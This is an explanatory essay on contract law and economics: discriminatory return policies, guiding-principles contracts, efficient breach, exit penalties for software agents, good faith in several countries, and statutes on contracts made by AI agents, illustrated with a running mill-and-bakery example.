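A field experiment found that stores treated customers differently by race even when the customers were equally persistent. In *Discriminatory Enforcement of Consumer Contracts*, Furth-Matzkin (2022) sent 19 testers without receipts to return about 200 unworn items of clothing to 59 Chicago stores whose policies required one. The testers dressed alike and used the same script. White testers immediately got a refund, store credit or an exchange 74% of the time, compared with 59% for Black testers. Testers were told to ask for a manager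 if the clerk didn't offer a refund at once, and the gap widened among those who did. Because everyone complained in the same words, differences in willingness to complain can't explain these results, which reflect how staff used their discretion. Clerks may still be screening out some opportunists while also misjudging honest customers by race.

This weakens the case for leaving leniency to unrecorded judgment, whether a person or an AI agent exercises it. A store could have an AI agent apply one written rule for exceptions to every customer and check the results by group, which is hard to do with hundreds of clerks. But the agent's judgment could be biased too, and a rule that customers can discover is less useful for screening them. The store would also learn less from complaints if every shopper had an agent that complained automatically, and it might then have to make exceptions for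 almost everyone or almost no one.

### Writing fairness into the contract

Frydlinger and Hart (2023), in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, propose that the parties write their relationship-preserving norms into the contract as guiding principles, to be applied when something happens that the contract doesn't cover. The six principles are loyalty, equity, honesty, integrity, autonomy and reciprocity. Loyalty means treating the other side's interests as comparable in importance to one's own, and equity means seeking a proportionate division of resources and risks. The parties work out the principles in a series of meetings, check the price and other terms against them, and set up regular talks for the life of the contract.

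The model builds on the idea that a contract acts as a reference point for what people feel they deserve. In its running example, a Canadian health authority pays a group of hospital doctors a fixed budget. Family doctors then stop treating their patients in the hospital, so the group's workload jumps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that enough extra staff would cost the authority $45,000 and spare the doctors hardship worth $90,000. The authority can pay for all, some or none of the extra staff. Doctors who get less than they feel entitled to will "shade", meaning they perform grudgingly, and each dollar of grievance costs the authority 40 cents.

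If neither side cares about the other, the authority offers nothing and the doctors feel entitled to everything. In principle, the doctors could pay the authority to hire the staff, but Frydlinger and Hart doubt that people will pay for what they think the other side already owes them. With guiding principles, each side gives some weight w to the other's interests and considers the right concession to be the one that maximizes (1 − w) × √(own gain) + w × √(other's gain), with gains measured from each side's worst outcome. (The square root, one of several curves the model allows, makes lopsided outcomes less attractive.) The table compares w = 0 with w = 1/3.

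| | w = 0 | w = 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the concession the authority makes | 0 | 1/3 |
| Share the doctors feel entitled to | 1 | 8/9 |
| Loss from conceding too little | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| Loss from shading | $36,000 | $20,000 |
| Total loss | $81,000 | $50,000 |

The principles help here by leading the authority to concede more and the doctors to expect less. The two sides still do not agree, and a good deal of waste remains. Free renegotiation would eliminate the loss from conceding too little, but not the shading.

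However, the model assumes that writing the principles down raises w, which is what a skeptic would question. It also leaves out the cost of the meetings. Because it assumes that each side can observe the other's costs and benefits, it doesn't help a bakery that suspects the mill of inflating its costs. A dishonest mill could even cite equity to support its request.

The evidence for the proposal consists of case studies and interviews. In one case, a health authority on Vancouver Island and its doctors had a conventional contract that left the budget unclear when workloads rose. After repeated requests for more paid hours failed, some doctors refused to admit patients from the emergency room, and in 2015 the administration temporarily suspended some of them. The two sides signed a contract with guiding principles in 2018. The contract didn't cover pandemics. When one came and the number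 of patients fell by 60%, the doctors worked out a new schedule that cut their hours and pay but kept everyone employed. Jean Maskey, one of the doctors, said the principles were "at the root" of the improvement.

In the Netherlands, the consulting firm Accenture used to mark down its facilities contractor, ISS, for merely meeting the contract's requirements, and ISS responded by performing best when Accenture was measuring. Both companies say this stopped after they adopted the approach in 2017.

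The participants' accounts are plausible, but they are weak evidence about the principles themselves, because the parties also changed how often they met and how they shared information, and there was no comparison group. Frydlinger and Hart acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the principles from the rest of the process. Frydlinger also helped develop the approach and advises companies on it, though he did not work on these cases.

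### What changes when an agent manages the relationship

An agent that can enforce every right without using staff time removes one reason for leniency, but the more important reasons remain. If the bakery's agent claims every small credit, the mill's agent can do the same, and both firms lose the favors that the contract never required. The bakery might collect $2,000 a quarter in credits and lose $5,000 in goodwill. The agent would do more good by recording every lapse and usually letting it pass. It could then spot a pattern of bad faith sooner than a busy purchasing manager would. It could also state with each concession that the bakery keeps its rights in future, which reduces the legal risk of leniency. Prompt and complete enforcement makes sense when the counterparty will soon be gone or treats every concession as an invitation to ask for another.

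An agent also has no career, no friends at the mill and usually no reputation of its own. The mill will blame the bakery for what the agent does, so the condition for cooperation can still hold if the agent uses the bakery's values of s and d. An agent that aims only to maximize this quarter's savings in effect sets d to zero and will take any gain from exploitation, however small. Macaulay saw a human version of this problem in companies where sales departments disliked holding customers to the letter of a contract, while financial controllers leaned toward it. If the finance department sets the agent's goals, the agent may apply the controller's policy in every dealing without anyone having chosen it.

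Replacing an agent can also damage unwritten understandings. The retirements that set off some of the cotton disputes suggest that these understandings can depend on particular people. A company can swap one model for another overnight, and the new one may have only the contract's text to work from. Suppose a mill with the same stakes as the bakery sees a one-in-five chance each quarter that such a swap will end the understandings. Its d then falls from 0.93 to about 0.74, well below 6/7, and it has reason to take what it can now. The bakery can reduce this risk by recording past concessions and the reasons for them, and giving the record to each new agent. Guiding principles in the contract would also survive the change. But they work on people partly through conscience and resentment, and Frydlinger and Hart's cases offer no evidence that a language model would give the other side's interests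 more weight after reading them.

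## Is it acceptable to break an agreement and pay for the loss?

A firm can sometimes get out of a contract without the other side's forgiveness, because American courts rarely force anyone to perform. They usually make the party that breaks a contract pay expectation damages, enough money to put the other side where performance would have put it. Holmes wrote in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that the duty to keep a contract is "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it".

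Shavell (2005) says in *Is Breach of Contract Immoral?* that the American judge Holmes was describing the law, not praising breach. Later writers turned his description into advice. Robert Birmingham argued in 1970 that the law should encourage a party to break a contract if it can fully compensate the other side and still be better off, and Richard Posner agreed in his 1972 textbook. Charles Goetz and Robert Scott named the idea "efficient breach" in 1977. Klass (2014) says in *Efficient Breach* that it is now the best-known economic claim about contract law and the most criticized.

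### When breaking the flour contract pays

The mill owes the bakery flour at $1.00 per kg. The table shows what the mill will do in three situations if it cares only about money. In the third, the flour is worth $1.60 per kg to the bakery, but the bakery can prove only $1.30 in court.

| Per kg | Costs $1.20, worth $1.30 | Costs $1.50, worth $1.30 | Costs $1.50, worth $1.60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
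| Mill's loss if it delivers | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Damages if it doesn't | $0.30 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Mill's choice | Deliver | Break and pay | Break and pay |
| Combined gain from delivery | +$0.10 | −$0.20 | +$0.10 |

In the middle column, breaking the contract costs the mill $0.30 instead of $0.50. The bakery ends up $0.30 ahead with or without the flour, so nobody is worse off and the two firms avoid wasting $0.20. When flour costs $1.20, damages are higher than the loss from delivering, so the mill delivers. (If the bakery had paid in advance, the mill would owe $1.30 for not delivering and would make the same choices.)

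The mill makes the right choice in both cases without a clause about export bans and without proving its costs to anyone. This is why Shavell's *On the Design of Contracts and Remedies for Breach* treats damages as a substitute for detailed terms. A party that must pay for the harm will perform in roughly the situations where a fuller contract would have required it to.

### When damages fall short

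The mill's choice in the last column is a mistake. Perhaps the bakery is known for one loaf that needs this flour, and can't prove how many regular customers it will lose. The bakery receives $0.30 for a loss of $0.60, and the two firms together are $0.10 worse off than if the mill had delivered.

Such cases are probably common. *Why Breach of Contract May Not Be Immoral* (Shavell, 2009) lists several reasons why damages tend to be too low. Courts are reluctant to count losses that are hard to measure or that the other side couldn't have foreseen at signing. Damages also tend to leave out the cost of delay, and they don't cover the victim's legal fees. Shavell estimates that even a simple lawsuit might take 20 hours of a lawyer's time at $250 an hour, or $5,000, so nobody will sue over a smaller loss.

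At $0.30 per kg, the bakery's loss reaches $5,000 only after the mill has failed to deliver almost 17,000 kg, about two months' flour. A mill with less than two months of the contract left might therefore expect to pay nothing. It would then stop delivering even in the first column, where flour costs $1.20 and delivery still benefits the two firms together. An agent that could bring the bakery's claim for a few dollars would remove much of this temptation, though it couldn't prove losses that leave no evidence.

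### Should the mill ask first?

The mill could instead pay the bakery to release it from the contract. When the mill's cost is $1.50 per kg, any payment between $0.30 and $0.50 per kg leaves both firms better off than delivery would, as explained in the first section. A release saves the same $0.20 per kg as a breach.

Ian Macneil used this point against efficient breach in 1982. The arithmetic shows that the mill shouldn't make the flour, but whether the mill should be free to decide this alone depends on which would cost the firms more, negotiating a release beforehand or fighting over damages afterwards. Macneil thought the fight could easily cost more.

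Macneil's argument is stronger when agents can bargain cheaply. Cancelling the remaining 25,000 kg saves $5,000, and managers and lawyers could use up much of that in meetings, while two agents would use up very little. Bargaining also corrects the mistake in the last column. A bakery that values the flour at $1.60 per kg wouldn't release the mill for less than $0.60 per kg, and the mill wouldn't pay more than $0.50, so it would deliver.

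If the firms can bargain easily, they can prevent this waste even if the law lets the mill leave and pay only $0.30. The bakery can offer to raise the price to $1.25. The mill then loses $0.25 by delivering instead of $0.30 by leaving, and the bakery gains $0.35 instead of $0.30. But the bakery pays extra for flour that the mill already owed it. When bargaining is very easy, the right to break a contract affects how the firms divide the money more than what they produce.

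Agents that can easily exchange messages may still lie, however. A bakery that values the flour at $1.30 per kg can claim that it is worth $1.60 and demand $0.60 to release the mill. If the mill can't leave without consent, it may end up making the flour, which wastes $0.20 per kg. The right to leave and pay damages limits this bluff, because the bakery can't get more from a court than it can prove. So it seems reasonable for agents to ask for a release first and breach only if that fails, at least where damages come close to the real loss.

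### Did the mill promise flour, or flour or money?

None of this settles whether the mill is wrong to leave. *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (Shiffrin, 2007) starts from American law's definition of a contract as a promise that the courts will enforce. In ordinary morality, deliberately breaking a promise is a wrong that may deserve blame as well as compensation. Under contract law, courts generally don't punish it, and the victim is expected to look for a replacement. Shiffrin worries that, because people have to live under both sets of rules, a legal culture that readily accepts breach can make it harder for decent people to behave morally, though she doesn't want courts to enforce morality as such.

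Charles Fried, who treats contracts as promises, agreed with much of this. But in his response, *The Convergence of Contract and Promise*, he denied that awarding damages instead of ordering performance departs from the morality of promising.

Shavell defends breach on the ground that contracts are incomplete. He argues that the parties must do what the contract says about any event it explicitly covers, but that for other events their moral duty is to do what they know they would have agreed to if they had discussed them. Suppose the mill and the bakery had considered a clause requiring delivery even at a cost of $1.50. They could both do better with a clause under which the mill delivers nothing and pays $0.40. Sensible parties would therefore never require delivery when it costs more than it is worth. On this view, a mill that leaves because of the ban breaks no promise it really made.

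Shavell adds that paying full damages is good evidence of innocence. The mill wouldn't pay $0.30 to escape unless delivering cost it more than that, which means the flour cost more than it was worth to the bakery. But this inference fails when damages are too low, so Shavell accepts that many real breaches are morally suspect. He would like people's consciences to make up for the shortfall. The mill's agent should therefore compare the cost of delivering with its best estimate of the bakery's real loss, including the part the bakery could never prove.

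Shiffrin answered in *Could Breach of Contract Be Immoral?* (2009) that the remedy for breaking a duty doesn't tell us everything about the duty. She did not claim that every deliberate breach is immoral. She also pointed out that one side often knows more about a risk. In Shavell's example, a snow-clearing firm has its equipment stolen. Shiffrin suggested that the firm should perhaps have raised that risk or accepted responsibility for it, because it knows more about the risk than its customer does. Shavell replied that he had set unequal information aside, and that his conclusions would change if one side had kept quiet. This matters for the flour contract because a mill's agent that follows wheat markets all day will usually know more about export bans than a bakery's agent does.

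Markovits and Schwartz (2011), in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, defend damages, the usual remedy, on the different ground that critics have misread what the parties promised. In their view, a commercial seller typically promises either to deliver or to pay what delivery would have been worth, so a seller that pays has kept its promise. They conclude that damages are consistent with the morality of promising.

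A buyer might agree to this partly because the price is lower. Suppose there is a 10% chance that flour will cost $1.50. If it does, a bakery with a right to insist on delivery could sell the mill a release for about $0.40, ten cents more than its damages. A 10% chance of an extra ten cents is worth about one cent per kg, so the mill would charge $1.01 instead of $1.00 for a contract with that right. The bakery therefore loses nothing on average by accepting the weaker right, and it avoids bargaining over releases.

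In a reply to critics, Markovits and Schwartz (2012) say their formal result assumes that the parties are sophisticated and rational, maximize expected profit, can choose any of the main remedies, and can prove everything relevant in court. The result therefore doesn't cover the bakery that can't prove the $0.30. The assumption that the parties are sophisticated and rational also fits two large companies better than a family bakery that clicked "accept".

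In her reply, *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?* (2012), Shiffrin rejects their interpretation of what the parties promised. In *Rethinking Contract Remedies* (2022), Jiménez faults both sides for failing to distinguish what a party has a right to from what a court will do if the party doesn't get it. On that view, the mill can owe only flour, even though a court would just order it to pay money.

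Much of this dispute is about what silence in a contract means, which the parties can often settle themselves. In a later paper, *Who Owns What?*, Markovits and Schwartz distinguish a buyer who purchases particular goods from one who purchases their value to the buyer. Only an order to deliver protects the first buyer, while damages are enough to protect the second. Two agents could state in one sentence which kind of deal they are making.

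### How people judge a deliberate breach

Most people's instincts are closer to Shiffrin's, as Shavell concedes. He asked 41 people about a renovator who abandons a kitchen job because the price of equipment has risen sharply. They rated the breach on a scale from 1 (definitely unethical) to 5 (definitely ethical), with 3 as neutral.

| What respondents learned | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Only that costs had risen | 2.41 |
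| The two sides would have agreed to cancel in this event | 3.00 |
| They would have agreed that the job must go ahead | 1.56 |
| The renovator pays for all of the homeowner's losses | 3.56 |

The survey was small, but its results support Shavell's claim that people judge a breach less harshly once they think about what the parties would have wanted. The design made the claim easier to support, though, because respondents were told what the parties would have wanted, while a real homeowner would have only the renovator's word for it.

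People also care about motives, which play no part in the theory of efficient breach. In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009) used online questionnaires to ask people about the consequences for the party that broke the contract in invented cases. Respondents were more punitive toward a contractor who left to make more money than toward one who left to avoid a loss, and more punitive toward someone who deliberately broke a contract than toward someone who caused an identical loss through carelessness.

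Suppose that costs never rise, but a rival bakery offers the mill $1.60 per kg for the same flour. The mill could sell to the rival, pay our bakery $0.30 and keep $1.30 instead of $1.00. An economist would approve, since the flour goes to the firm that values it more. But our bakery could have resold the flour for $1.60 itself, so it is likely to feel that the mill has taken its profit. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010) write in *Breach Is for Suckers* that people often see breach as exploitation. They found that people who see a breach this way get angry and want to retaliate, even at a cost to themselves. If the mill's agent counts only the damages, it will underestimate the cost of such a breach.

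Many people hesitate to break an agreement even when they would profit from the breach. In *Incentives to Breach*, Wilkinson-Ryan had participants play a game in which they could earn rising amounts by breaking a deal with an anonymous partner, and they wanted a substantial premium before they would break it. Language models may or may not share this reluctance.

Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron's respondents were also less punitive when the contractor asked to settle the damages before breaking the contract than when the breach had already happened. This is another reason for an agent to ask for a release before it stops delivering. In a later experiment, *Do Liquidated Damages Encourage Breach?* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2010) found that people thought about breach differently if the contract itself stated the damages. Wilkinson-Ryan argues that such a clause makes clear what each side expects, so a party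 that leaves and pays doesn't go back on a shared understanding.

### Exit fees for software agents

Computer scientists proposed agreements of this kind for software long before language models could negotiate. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) defines a leveled commitment contract as one in which each side may withdraw at any time by paying the other a penalty fixed at signing. The commitment grows stronger as the penalty rises, until it is practically binding.

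The design suits software because the agents don't have to list every event that might upset the deal, and nobody has to verify which event occurred. An agent can decide whether to leave by comparing the penalty with what it would gain, without negotiating. Mitsubishi used such contracts in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

A preset penalty could also solve the problem of unprovable losses. If the bakery knows at signing that losing the flour would cost it $0.60 per kg, it can ask for an exit fee of that amount and agree to pay a slightly higher price in return. The mill would then leave only when flour cost more than $1.60. American courts can refuse to enforce the fee, however, if they regard it as a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss.

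Sandholm and Lesser give an example in which both sides are uncertain about their other offers. A buyer needs one job done, and a seller has time to do one job. Later, one other seller will offer to do the buyer's job for between $0 and $100, and one other customer will offer the first seller between $0 and $110, with every amount equally likely. On average, the buyer expects to pay $50 elsewhere and the seller expects to earn $55. No binding contract can suit both, because the buyer won't agree to pay more than $50 and the seller won't agree to take less than $55.

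Now let them agree on a price of $52.50 with exit penalties.

| | Buyer | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average result without a contract | Pays $50 | Earns $55 |
| Penalty for withdrawing | $26.25 | $30 |
| Would withdraw, if sure that the other side will stay, when the outside offer is | Under $26.25 | Over $82.50 |
| Actually withdraws when the outside offer is | Under $20.50 | Over $90.24 |
| Average result with the contract | Pays $44.94 | Earns $59.81 |

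Both parties do better than they would without a contract, because each can leave for an unusually good offer and receives compensation when the other leaves.

The third and fourth rows differ because each side hopes that the other will withdraw first. Suppose the seller has an outside offer of $85. Withdrawing leaves it with $55 after the penalty, which is $2.50 more than the contract price. But there is a roughly 20% chance that the buyer is about to withdraw. If the seller waits and that happens, it can take the $85 without paying the $30 penalty, and it also collects $26.25 from the buyer. On average, waiting is worth about $4 more than withdrawing, so the seller stays in the contract.

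If the buyer's outside offer is $25, the buyer stays for the same reason. Each would have been better off if it alone had withdrawn, and together they missed a gain of $60, since the seller could have earned $85 elsewhere while the buyer paid someone else $25. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that rational agents will sometimes keep contracts they ought to break.

They proved that exit penalties can help anyway. In some situations, like this one, no binding contract benefits both sides but a contract with penalties does. They also proved that any binding contract can be improved for both sides if the buyer's outside price might fall below what the seller expects to earn elsewhere, or if the seller's outside offer might rise above what the buyer expects to pay elsewhere. This proof requires a limit on how extreme the other side's offers can be. Penalties never have to make things worse, because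 the parties can set them so high that nobody will leave.

These results hold whether the two agents announce their decisions together or one after the other. If they decide in turn, the second has no reason to wait and withdraws when its own offer is good enough. If they decide together, they can exchange encrypted decisions and then reveal the keys, so that neither sees the other's choice before making its own. *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm and Zhou, 1999) showed that the different rules give the same total benefit on average, provided the agents choose the best price and penalties for each rule and care only about average gains, not risk.

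Agents built on language models could talk to each other, which this model leaves out. The seller with the $85 offer could propose that both sides cancel and pay nothing, and a buyer holding a $25 offer should agree. But the buyer would then know that the seller wants to leave, and may demand money for its consent.

Exit penalties work less well when the relationship has made one side vulnerable. Sandholm and Lesser considered a seller that must turn down a firm outside offer in order to sign. If the seller's remaining alternative is poor enough, no set of penalties does better than a binding contract. Their model doesn't include relationship-specific investment, but a mill that has spent $50,000 on a grinder for one bakery is in a similar position. An exit fee covering only the profit on undelivered flour would leave the mill with a machine it couldn't use, so it should ask for a much larger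 fee or a contract that the bakery can't leave.

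## What does good faith require, and can software meet the requirement?

A firm can hurt its trading partner without breaking any written term. If the flour contract lets the mill choose its delivery hours, the mill's agent could send every truck at three in the morning until the bakery agrees to pay more. If the contract lets the bakery order whatever flour it needs, the bakery's agent could order far more than usual during a shortage and resell the surplus. The victim can get damages only if a court counts such tactics as a breach, which the duty of good faith allows in many legal systems.

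### The duty in the United States

Under section 1-304 of the Uniform Commercial Code, every contract for the sale of goods, such as flour, imposes "an obligation of good faith in its performance and enforcement". Section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, has almost the same rule for contracts in general. According to the legal scholar Gordley, nearly every state recognizes the duty.

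The Code's standard definition of good faith is "honesty in fact and the observance of reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing". Honesty depends on what a party actually believed, and fair dealing on how its conduct compares with accepted practice in the trade. Farnsworth's *Ten Questions About Good Faith and Fair Dealing* discusses these as the subjective and objective aspects of the duty. CALI's *Official Comments to Article 3*, which reproduces comments on the Code's rules for checks and similar documents, distinguishes unfair conduct from a lack of ordinary care. An agent that sends a truck to the wrong town by mistake may put the mill in breach, but it hasn't acted in bad faith.

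The duty of good faith is narrow. The official comment printed with DC Code's *Obligation of good faith* (2019) explains that nobody can sue for bad faith alone. A party that acts in bad faith either breaches a specific duty in the contract or loses a right it would otherwise have had. Courts should read the contract in its commercial setting, but there is no separate duty to be fair or reasonable. So when wheat becomes expensive, the duty of good faith gives the bakery no general obligation to accept less flour or to pay more than $1.00 for it.

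Two cases about bank loans show how far courts disagree on the limits of good faith. In *KMC v Irving Trust* (1985), a bank had agreed to lend a grocery business up to $3.5 million, then refused an advance within that limit without warning, and the business collapsed. The contract didn't require notice, but an appeals court upheld a $7.5 million verdict because good faith required notice unless the bank had a valid business reason for acting so suddenly. In *Kham & Nate's Shoes v First Bank of Whiting* (1990), the contract let the bank stop lending on five days' notice, and it did so to a struggling shoe retailer. Another appeals court found nothing wrong with this. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that firms with negotiated contracts are "entitled to enforce them to the letter", and criticized the earlier decision. The cases are easiest to reconcile if good faith fills gaps in a contract but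 doesn't override its terms.

Under the Code, two agents can't agree to disclaim the duty of good faith. The parties may set the standards by which a court will judge their good faith, as long as those standards aren't manifestly unreasonable. A mill and a bakery that want firm terms can still get most of what they want by writing the terms precisely.

### Taking back what the bargain gave away

Judges and scholars have struggled to define bad faith. Feinman (2014) describes a long debate between two answers. Robert Summers thought that good faith has no general meaning and only excludes various kinds of bad behavior, such as slacking off or abusing a power to set terms. Steven Burton proposed a more definite test in *Breach of Contract and the Common Law Duty to Perform in Good Faith*, first published in 1980. Under this test, a party acts in bad faith when it uses its discretion under a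 contract to take back an opportunity it gave up by signing.

A mill that agrees to a fixed price gives up the chance to charge more when its costs rise. If flour now costs $1.20 to make and the mill's agent uses its control of delivery hours to force the price up, the mill is taking back that chance. This is bad faith even if the contract allows deliveries at any hour. The bakery's agent acts in good faith when it insists on flour at $1.00, because the bakery never gave up its right to the fixed price it bargained for.

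The answers are the same at $1.50 if the fixed price was meant to cover shocks like the ban. The bakery wastes $0.20 per kg by insisting on delivery, but it recaptures nothing it gave up. Burton's test is about loyalty to the bargain, so it won't always prevent waste. If neither side had the ban in mind, the mill can argue that it never gave up the chance to escape one. But the contract gives the mill no discretion over whether to deliver, so that argument falls under the law of changed circumstances.

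The test also makes motives important, since the same order may be placed in good faith or bad. Suppose the bakery may order as much flour as it needs, usually about 8,000 kg a month. After the ban, a rival would pay $1.60 per kg, and the bakery's agent orders an extra 4,000 kg at $1.00. If the bakery has just won a contract to supply a hospital, the order is probably in good faith. If it plans to resell the flour for a $2,400 profit, it is using the mill's promise to speculate in flour, an opportunity it gave up by agreeing to buy only what it needs.

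Good faith also restricts how a party may ask for new terms. Under the drafters' comments on changes to sales contracts, found in CALI's *Official Comments to Article 2*, a modification is ineffective if a party extorts it without a legitimate commercial reason. A market shift that would make a party lose money on the contract can be a legitimate reason. The mill may therefore ask for relief at either $1.20 or $1.50. But if its costs haven't risen and it threatens to stop deliveries just before the bakery's busiest week, the bakery can later challenge the higher price even though its agent accepted it.

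### Canada, England and Germany

Canada's Supreme Court recognized good faith as a general principle of contract law in *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014). Bhasin sold education savings plans for Can-Am under a contract that renewed automatically every three years unless one side gave notice. Can-Am misled him about its plan to give his territory to a rival, then gave notice, as the contract allowed. The court held that parties must not lie to or knowingly mislead each other about matters directly linked to performance, whatever their contract says. Bhasin received $87,000. In *Callow v Zollinger* (2020), the court applied the duty to a customer that had decided to end a snow-clearing contract but led the contractor to believe it was likely to be renewed.

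In *Wastech* (2021), the court held that a party must use a discretion in a way connected to the purposes for which the contract granted it. Wastech hauled garbage for the Vancouver area's regional authority and earned more from trips to a distant landfill. The authority could choose the landfill, and one year it sent so much garbage to a nearer one that Wastech missed its profit target. Wastech lost because the discretion was granted partly so that the authority could run the disposal system efficiently. The parties had foreseen the risk at signing and chosen not to guarantee the profit. As in Burton's account, the authority's reason for acting mattered, and the harm to Wastech was not enough to show bad faith.

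English judges have generally preferred specific rules, such as those against misrepresentation, to a broad duty of good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords held that an agreement to negotiate in good faith is unenforceable. In *Yam Seng* (2013), however, the High Court implied a duty of honesty into a contract between a company that licensed Manchester United fragrances and a distributor to whom it had given false information. The judge, George Leggatt, suggested that long-term contracts built on trust and cooperation often carry a duty of good faith. Another judge applied this idea in 2019 to the Post Office's contracts with the people who ran its branches. But in *MSC v Cottonex* (2016), the Court of Appeal warned that parties would use a general principle of good faith to undermine agreed terms as often as to support them.

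Germany gives judges the most freedom of the four countries. Section 242 of its Civil Code requires people to perform as good faith demands, with regard to customary practice. In 1923, after hyperinflation had made old debts almost worthless, the country's highest court used that section to let a lender demand more than the face value of a mortgage. *Good Faith Performance* traces the American rule to Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code, who took the general duty from the German code. He did not adopt the German judges' willingness to adjust contracts.

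### When circumstances change

The export ban tests this difference. Under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller needn't deliver if delivery has become impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed wouldn't happen. An older official comment, in Hawaii Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, lists this excuse among particular applications of good faith. The drafters mention embargoes that sharply raise costs, which helps the mill. But courts have been strict. In 1975 a federal court in Pennsylvania knew of no case in which a cost increase of less than 100% had been enough. The mill's costs have risen by 50% in one version of the story and 88% in the other, so it would probably lose in both. Even if it won, a court would usually release it from delivery without setting a new price.

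French law now goes further. In 1876, France's highest civil court refused to raise irrigation fees that a contract had fixed in the 1560s. Article 1195 of the French Civil Code, in force since 2016, reversed that position. If an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively costly for a party that hadn't accepted the risk, that party may ask to renegotiate, but it must keep performing during the talks. If the talks fail, the two sides can agree to end the contract or jointly ask a judge to adapt it. If they can't agree within a reasonable time, either can ask a judge to revise the contract or end it.

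UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organization in Rome, publishes principles for international contracts with similar articles on hardship. Hardship requires an event that fundamentally upsets the balance of the contract, is beyond the disadvantaged party's control, and is outside the risks that party took on. The disadvantaged party must ask for talks promptly and give reasons. In the 1994 commentary, UNIDROIT suggested that a 50% change in cost or value would probably be enough, but it dropped the figure from later editions. The principles bind the mill and the bakery only if the parties choose them or a tribunal decides to apply them.

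Under section 313 of the German code, a court first considers whether the parties would have made a different contract had they foreseen the change. This resembles Shavell's test for whether a breach is immoral. The mill must also show that holding it to the contract would be unreasonable, given how the contract divides the risks. This is hard to show, because a seller at a fixed price normally bears the risk of rising costs. But if the mill succeeds, the bakery has to cooperate in adapting the contract. Germany's highest civil court held in 2011 that a party that refuses can owe damages.

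| | If the mill asks for new terms and the bakery refuses |
| --- | --- |
| United States | The old terms stand unless delivery has become impracticable |
| England | The old terms stand unless the ban makes performance radically different from what was agreed |
| France | The mill keeps delivering, and a judge may later revise or end the contract |
| Germany | The mill can ask a court to adapt the contract, or can end it if no reasonable adaptation is possible |
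| UNIDROIT principles | The mill keeps delivering, and a court may later adapt or end the contract |

English and American lawyers have several reasons for resisting a duty to renegotiate. A fixed price already assigns the risk of rising costs, and the bakery may have paid extra to avoid that risk. Firms that want a hardship clause can write one. A judge who sets a new price knows less about the flour business than either side. And if a court may reopen the price, a firm has less reason to make investments that depend on fixed terms.

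The French rule answers some of these worries. Parties can opt out by accepting the risk in advance, and a mill that must deliver at a loss of $0.50 per kg while it negotiates loses about $4,000 a month, which discourages frivolous requests. That loss also gives the bakery a reason to stall, although two agents could finish negotiating in an afternoon. A harder problem is that hardship rules are based mainly on how badly one side is doing, but the case for changing the contract depends just as much on what the flour is worth to the other side. If the flour costs $1.50 to make, the judge should end the contract, because no revised price can make delivery worthwhile for both firms. If it costs $1.20, a new price usually wouldn't prevent any waste.

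### What the statutes on automated contracts settle

All of these duties fall on the mill and the bakery, so an agent's conduct matters only if the law treats it as theirs. American statutes settled this for making contracts before language models existed. Hoffman's May 2026 essay, *Agentic...Zombies?*, points to section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. Under that section, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. A federal statute, the E-SIGN Act, also protects contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

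The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a broader set of rules in 2024 as a model for national legislatures. Its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2025) covers performance as well as formation, including changes to a contract, termination and the use of agreed remedies. A court may not reject an automated action just because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. If a mill's agent sends trucks at three in the morning, for example, the mill is treated as having sent them. A party also can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule on the grounds that a machine did it.

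Under an optional article on surprises, the bakery could not rely on an action by the mill's agent if the mill couldn't reasonably have expected it and the bakery knew, or should have known, that the mill didn't expect it. If the mill's agent suddenly offers flour at one cent per kg, the bakery's agent shouldn't be able to hold the mill to that price. (Courts have already faced such disputes over trades made by simpler algorithms, as the next section explains.) *Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft from May, offers firms several ways to handle surprises by contract. In one option, the surprised firm must notify the other promptly, and the two then review the action together and decide whether it should count. Firms can adopt this small duty to talk without legislation.

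None of this determines what good faith means when software performs the contract. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law acknowledges that good faith may require an inquiry into a party's state of mind. The drafters considered a rule to help judges with that inquiry, and one suggestion was to look at how the party had designed the system and the circumstances in which it put the system to use. They left the rule out because national laws and individual cases vary too much, so judges will have to work out which factors are relevant.

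### Does it matter that the agents have no minds?

Three groups of scholars gave different answers in 2026. In *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, Toomey (2026) starts from a basic doctrine of American law, that a contract depends on what people say and do, not on what they privately mean. Taken literally, this would mean that two language models could form a binding contract by agreeing to trade 1,000 widgets for $1,000, which Toomey considers absurd. He argues that words may have no meaning when no one means to communicate them, as when clouds happen to form a sentence. He adds that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, all concern people with minds. He concludes that words matter only as evidence of what people really agreed to.

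Hoffman accepts much of this theory but doubts that it fits the cases courts will see. Toomey's models have no connection to anyone's affairs, whereas the mill and the bakery have money at stake and chose to deploy their agents. A supplier that has already shipped goods has relied on the deal, whatever a model meant. If "my agent did it, not me" were a good defense, companies would deploy agents more recklessly. Air Canada tried a similar defense after its chatbot promised a customer a refund that its policy didn't allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Toomey does accept that two people can agree to abide by an algorithm's output, so he and Hoffman disagree most about cases in which a firm authorized an agent but never knew what the agent was agreeing to.

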